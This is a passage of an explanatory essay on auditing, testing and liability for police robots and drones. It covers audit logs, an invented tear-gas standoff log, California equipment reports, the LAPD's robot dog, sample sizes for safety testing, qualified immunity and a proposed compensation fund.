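A model's estimate of the probability that a threat is imminent could appear on the operator's screen, but it should not satisfy the condition in the third line, even if it is above 90 percent. Courts have resisted putting numbers on such judgments. Rane describes *McCullough v. State*, a 1983 case in which a Nevada trial judge told jurors that proof beyond a reasonable doubt was about seven and a half on a scale of ten. The state's supreme court reversed, calling the concept "inherently qualitative". A number would also hide how often the alarm is false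 where few people are armed.

In Dallas, the bomb would have passed the program's checks for approval and visibility, because the chief had approved it and the operator could see Johnson through the robot's camera. The warning was hours old, so the program would have prompted officers for a new one or a reason not to give it. They could have answered that a warning would let Johnson shoot the robot. No public account shows that anybody considered gas, so the program would also have stopped there until someone wrote down why gas would not work. That might have taken a minute. The written answers would not have settled whether the threat was imminent, which people still dispute, but they would have recorded what the police believed at the time.

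The same program would have enforced San Francisco's short-lived policy badly. That policy let officers either try alternatives or conclude that none would work, and a computer can verify only that somebody typed in the conclusion. Officers in a hurry could paste the same sentence every time. But if a man is stabbing a hostage, typing even one sentence takes too long, so the program should accept a few spoken words and record them.

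The line about the operator's switch adds little for an explosive, which nobody can stop partway.

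## Auditing a robot's use of force

When an officer shoots somebody, investigators can interview the officer and watch the body-camera video. A robot's operator may have been watching a screen in a van down the street while software controlled some of the robot's movements. To separate the operator's actions from the software's, investigators need a log recorded automatically as events happen.

The log should show an auditor who authorised the force, exactly what they authorised and when. It should also record what the operator saw on screen, which can differ from what the robot's camera captured because video sometimes arrives late or breaks up. The camera footage is better evidence of what the suspect was doing, but the screen recording is better evidence of whether the operator acted reasonably, because *Graham* bars judging that with hindsight.

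The log needs separate entries for the operator's commands and the robot's actions. If it records only that the robot released gas, an auditor can't tell whether the operator pressed a button or the software acted by itself. The log should also include the software version, because an update can change how a robot responds to the same command. Delays, lost signals and rejected commands should be recorded too. If an operator tried three times to fire a locked weapon, the department should know about it, even though the weapon didn't fire.

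### A log from an invented standoff

Suppose a man with a knife has barricaded himself in a flat. The city, which is invented, lets police robots release tear gas under four rules:

- A deputy chief must approve each canister, and the approval expires after ten minutes.
- The robot must broadcast a warning at least one minute before releasing gas.
- The gas launcher must lock whenever the operator's video is more than one second late.
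- The robot may run only software that the city has tested, which is version 3.1.

| Time | Recorded by | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 21:40:05 | Robot | Starts up with software version 3.2 |
| 21:52:30 | Command post | Deputy chief approves one canister, until 22:02:30 |
| 21:58:10 | Robot | Plays the gas warning |
| 22:01:46 | Robot | Video delay rises from 0.2 to 2.6 seconds |
| 22:01:48 | Robot's camera | Man drops the knife and raises his hands |
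| 22:01:50 | Operator's tablet | Operator presses "release"; the screen shows the picture from 22:01:47 |
| 22:01:51 | Robot | Releases the first canister |
| 22:03:20 | Robot | Releases the second canister; no command received |

The approval and the warning for the first canister were in order, but the robot should have rejected the command because the video was 2.6 seconds late. The operator saw the man holding a knife on the video, but the man had his hands up when the operator gassed him. Whether the operator was at fault depends on whether the tablet displayed the delay, which this log doesn't record.

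The worst breach is in the last entry. Nobody ordered the second canister, the deputy chief had approved only one, and that approval had expired 50 seconds earlier. A possible cause is in the first entry, which shows that the robot was running a software version the city had never tested. An auditor could run the same inputs through version 3.1 to see whether it would have locked the launcher and held back the second canister.

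The audit depends on accurate clocks. If the tablet's clock ran three seconds fast, the operator actually pressed the button before the man dropped the knife, which weakens the case against the operator. The devices need to synchronise their clocks, and somebody outside the department should receive a copy of the log as the machines write it, so that nobody can alter it later. Even a perfect log would not settle whether the police should have used gas at all.

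### What California's equipment reports reveal

Published police records contain much less detail than this. The annual reports that AB 481 requires consist mostly of counts. In its report for 2025, the San Francisco Police Department listed 17 ground robots. Officers used ThrowBots, small camera robots they can toss into a building, seven times during tactical operations and search warrants. They used the other robots only in training. The department reported no injuries, complaints or violations involving ground robots.

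From this, a reader can be fairly confident that no ground robot hurt anyone in San Francisco that year. The report also lists 31 flash-bangs and several kinds of gas without specifying how officers delivered them, but they probably didn't use robots, since the ThrowBot is a scouting robot and the larger robots were used only in training. Threats are harder to rule out. The department wrote that ThrowBots helped to "further de-escalate incidents" but described none of the seven incidents. The entry would read the same whether officers used a ThrowBot to look into an empty room or rolled it up to a frightened man while threatening to use gas next.

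The numbers for 2023 were higher. 48 Hills' *Cops used robots for search warrants, and now want a robot dog* reports 48 uses of ThrowBots that year and two of a large bomb robot, one of them "during a warrant service to render a residence safe to enter". The reporter, Tim Redmond, asked police for more detail about the robots but had received no answer when he published. The 2025 report does not explain why the ThrowBot figure fell from 48 to seven.

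San Francisco's drone figures are even less informative. The San Francisco Police Department's *AB 481 2025 Annual Report* (2026), a slide presentation, lists about 1,122 deployments between January and August 2025, a total that mixes training flights with patrols, investigations and emergencies. It gives no total for the last four months of the year, though it links to flight logs. It also states that officers did not use submachine guns "in 2024", a line probably copied from the previous year's report. The error is small, but it appears in a document whose main message is that staff checked and found nothing wrong. The report says that two public meetings on it drew no feedback.

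Other cities' reports have similar gaps. Santa Ana's report for 2024–25 counted 30 deployments of military equipment to "field based incidents", but LAist found no summaries of why or how police had used it. The Los Angeles City Controller's *Audit* found that the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) did not detail "when, why, and how" it used military equipment, and did not track grenades and tear gas effectively.

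Berkeley has a better method. Its police equipment ordinance counts a deployment whenever an officer points equipment at someone, or otherwise deploys it, where the person could reasonably take this as an attempt to make them comply. The City of Berkeley's *Attachments for ODPA Memorandum to the PAB* include a table that briefly describes each incident in 2025. In one, officers searching a rooftop aimed a rifle at a man to make him comply. In another, they had a launcher ready but did not point it. Police used a throwable robot twice, both times while serving warrants outside the city, and never deployed their bomb robot.

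Many of the Berkeley entries list a weapon as "deployed but not used" without showing whether anyone pointed it. Still, the definition would work well for armed robots, because a robot waiting outside a bedroom door with a gas canister is a threat even if the canister stays shut. The Massachusetts bill, H.5444, would require a record of every use of an armed robot but has no such definition.

### Los Angeles's robot dog

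The LAPD publishes much fuller accounts of its Spot robot. The department's *Quadruped Unmanned Ground Vehicle Yearly Inspection Report* (2025) describes four deployments between July 2024 and June 2025 and gives the date, place and approving senior officer for each.

In September 2024, the robot searched a North Hollywood property after a police shooting there. It opened one door, but then its gripper camera failed and it could not open the next, so a police dog team finished the search and found nobody. In March 2025, it checked a building after police had shot at a man with a rifle and arrested him.

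The December 2024 case is more interesting to an auditor. A man wanted for an assault with a sword had shut himself in a third-floor flat in Hollywood. After a commander approved the use of the robot, officers found signs that he might have climbed into the flat next door, so they sent the robot there instead. Its thermal camera detected possible heat under a pile of belongings, and during the search the man came out and surrendered. The report does not establish whether the approval covered the neighbour's home, or whether police had a warrant or the neighbour's consent. It also omits what officers said to the man before he came out.

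In February 2025 the robot approached a shed where police thought an armed man was hiding. The man talked with officers, then came out holding a pistol and ran off. Police arrested him later. The robot's operator did not record the robot's video, but the operator's body camera recorded the incident. A body camera might capture the operator's tablet at an angle, but that footage is a poor substitute for the robot's own video.

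The LAPD nevertheless concluded that the four deployments had "adhered to all established protocols and procedures". The SWAT team, which operates the robot, did the evaluation. The narratives don't suggest that the robot used force, and they are detailed enough that a reader would probably notice if it had. They are less useful on threats, and they omit the times, commands and software versions that an auditor would need.

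The robot had come closer to physical intervention in late 2023, when officers used it to try to contain a gun while they negotiated with a man on a bus, according to NBC Los Angeles. Moving a robot between a man and a gun is a sensible way to avoid shooting him, but he could easily see it as a threat.

The city council also loosened its 2023 requirement for quarterly reports, switching to twice-yearly reports in September 2024. But this report covered a full year, and the police commission sent it to the council in October 2025, 13 months after the first deployment.

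### Chula Vista's dashboard

Chula Vista publishes the most data of any department covered here. Its drones had flown more than 25,000 missions by 8 May 2026, according to the Chula Vista Police Department (2026). They arrived first 17,170 times, in 97 seconds on average, and assisted in 4,138 arrests. On 4,629 calls, officers did not need to go. The public can view a dashboard of drone activity and, on a separate website, a map and a brief explanation of each flight.

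None of these published totals covers force. The department says that the video has often given officers time to find alternatives to force, and its story of the man with the cigarette lighter is a good example. But the department does not say in how many drone-assisted arrests officers used force or pointed a gun. With that number, and the same figure for similar arrests without a drone, researchers could start to test the claim. They would have to compare the two carefully, since police may send drones to more dangerous calls.

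According to the Chula Vista Police Department's *Drone Program*, the figures in its flight records may sometimes differ from the actual flights. The dashboard and the flight maps come from separate databases, and both rely partly on manual data entry. Video would be better evidence, but a court ordered the city to release drone footage only after about four years of litigation, according to UAS Vision's *Inside Chula Vista’s Drone Program*.

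### How many tests are enough?

A city should also test a robot before police use it, because records of past deployments can't prevent the first injury a faulty robot causes. According to the LAPD's *2023 Assembly Bill 481 Report and Policy Update*, the department may try out new equipment but may not put it into service, even as a pilot, until the Board of Police Commissioners approves. The commissioners therefore have to decide how many successful tests they want to see before approving a robot.

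Suppose a robot fails in a fraction *p* of trials, and the trials are independent of one another. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, set this chance to 5 percent and solve for *p*. When *p* is small, the answer is close to

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. A robot with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of completing all *n* trials without a failure. The table uses the exact formula because the approximation is less accurate when *n* is small.

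| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is below |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Los Angeles reported deploying its robot dog four times in 2024–25, and San Francisco used ThrowBots seven times in 2025. The gripper camera had a problem in North Hollywood, but even a perfect record over so few uses would show very little about how often the robots make mistakes. A hundred clean deployments would still be compatible with a robot that gasses the wrong person one time in 40.

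To prove that a weapon detector wrongly flags fewer than one unarmed person in a thousand, the rate needed in the earlier illustration, testers would have to run it on about 3,000 unarmed people in a row without a false alarm. At ten staged standoffs a day, 30,000 trials would take more than eight years.

With one failure in *n* trials, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, so demonstrating a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 47,000 trials. If engineers fix the fault and continue the same count, the total is misleading because the repaired robot runs different software. Strictly, the count should restart after every update that could affect the use of force. A city could reasonably accept fewer new trials after a small change, but it would be relying on the engineers' judgement that the change was small.

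The trials also have to resemble the conditions in which police will use the robot. A hundred runs down the same bright corridor with the same actor reveal little about how the robot would behave in a dark flat full of rubbish.

### What simulation adds

A simulator can run 30,000 standoffs overnight and repeat them after every update. Engineers can simulate a child running into the room, the radio link failing at the worst moment, or the suspect surrendering half a second before the shot. They could not safely stage any of these with live gas. They can also replay one scene thousands of times while changing a single detail, such as the lighting, to find what makes the robot fail.

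But 30,000 simulator runs without a failure limit only the failure rate in the simulator. Simulated people behave as the programmers expected, and simulated cameras fail only if someone programmed them to. The robots in McClurg's simulation never lost track of the attacker, but the LAPD's robot lost a camera in a hallway. The benchmarks for robot models have the same limitation, since a model's score on pictures applies only to pictures of that kind.

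Physical trials can reveal that a simulator underestimates a robot's failure rate. Suppose the simulator puts the rate at 1 in 10,000, and the real robot then fails three times in 300 staged standoffs. If the simulator were right, the chance of three or more failures would be less than 1 in 200,000, so it is almost certainly wrong. But 300 trials without a failure would show only that the rate is below 1 percent, so a claim of 1 in 10,000 would still rest mostly on trust in the simulator. That seems too weak a basis for a weapon, which is another reason to have a person decide on each use of force.

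### Who is liable?

Isaacs and colleagues classify the harms police robots might cause by what went wrong. If police misuse a robot that works as designed, the police should be liable, as if the robot were the officer's agent. The maker might also be liable if it should have foreseen the misuse, for example because it kept happening, and failed to fit a lock that would have prevented it.

If police give the robot a proper task and it malfunctions, the maker should usually pay. Isaacs and colleagues suggest borrowing *res ipsa loquitur*, a rule that lets a court infer negligence from the nature of an accident. The injured person would not have to find the faulty line of code, and the maker could use the robot's data to show that it was not to blame. Police might still be liable for sending a robot somewhere unsuitable. The paper's example is the nearly 400-pound patrol robot that New York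 police deployed in the Times Square subway station, where people could fall onto the tracks.

The robot might also succeed at a proper task but cause harm that nobody predicted, such as injuring bystanders while chasing and catching a bank robber. Isaacs and colleagues would perhaps hold both the police and the maker liable in this case. With self-driving cars, more automation generally shifts liability from the driver to the maker. For police robots they suggest the reverse, with a department liable for more if it lets the robot decide more. They see no evidence that robots judge people's intentions better than officers do, and they want police to have a strong reason to supervise closely. That seems right, as long as the maker remains liable for its own faults.

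In the hypothetical standoff, the maker looks most responsible for the first canister, because its lock failed. The operator shares the blame if the tablet showed the delay. The maker and the department both seem responsible for the second canister, because the maker's software released gas without a command and the department installed it untested. The software contributed to both releases but cannot pay damages, so a court would have to divide the damages among the people and organisations behind it, who could plausibly blame one another if there were no log.

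### Qualified immunity

The operator would probably claim qualified immunity against the gassed man's suit, so the man's lawyers would need an earlier case with very similar facts. They could cite rulings on force against people who had surrendered, but the operator would reply that none of them involved an officer watching video delayed by 2.6 seconds, and might well win. Proving that police broke the city's rules would not be enough, because violating a policy does not necessarily violate the Constitution.

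A city cannot claim qualified immunity. But the Supreme Court held in 1978 that a city is liable under section 1983 only if its own policy or custom caused the violation. The man would have to connect his injury to a city practice, such as installing untested updates, not just to one operator's mistake.

Isaacs and colleagues expect that lawyers may therefore focus on suing the makers. These lawsuits could make parts of the industry unprofitable for a while, unless legislatures give the makers immunity too. In any case, suing individual officers would probably change their behaviour less than one might hope, because their employers usually pay the damages.

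### A compensation fund

Because many victims would get nothing from the courts, Isaacs and colleagues propose a fund modelled on the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. Congress created that programme in the 1980s to pay people injured by vaccines without requiring them to prove fault, and a tax on vaccines finances it. Makers and buyers of police robots would pay into the new fund. A special court would decide claims, including those for violated constitutional rights. Qualified immunity would not apply, because claims would be against the fund, not an officer.

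Regulators would set the tax for each product according to its features, its safety mechanisms and past claims, so a maker that fitted a good lock would pay less. Past claims would be a poor guide at first because there would be so few, so regulators would have to give more weight to the safety mechanisms.

The comparison with vaccines works well for accidents, such as a patrol robot running over someone's foot, but less well for force, because police who send in gas intend to hurt the person inside, while nobody gives a vaccine to hurt the patient. If the fund paid everyone hurt by a robot, it would compensate a gunman whom police had lawfully stopped. If it paid only when the force was unjustified, the court would have to decide whether the police were at fault, which is the question a no-fault fund is supposed to avoid. A legislature could start by covering malfunctions and injured bystanders,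 where that question hardly arises.

Isaacs and colleagues also want an independent, public review after every use of force by a robot. Unlike a lawsuit, a review would happen even if the injured person could not find a lawyer, or if the gas had drifted into an empty room and hurt nobody.
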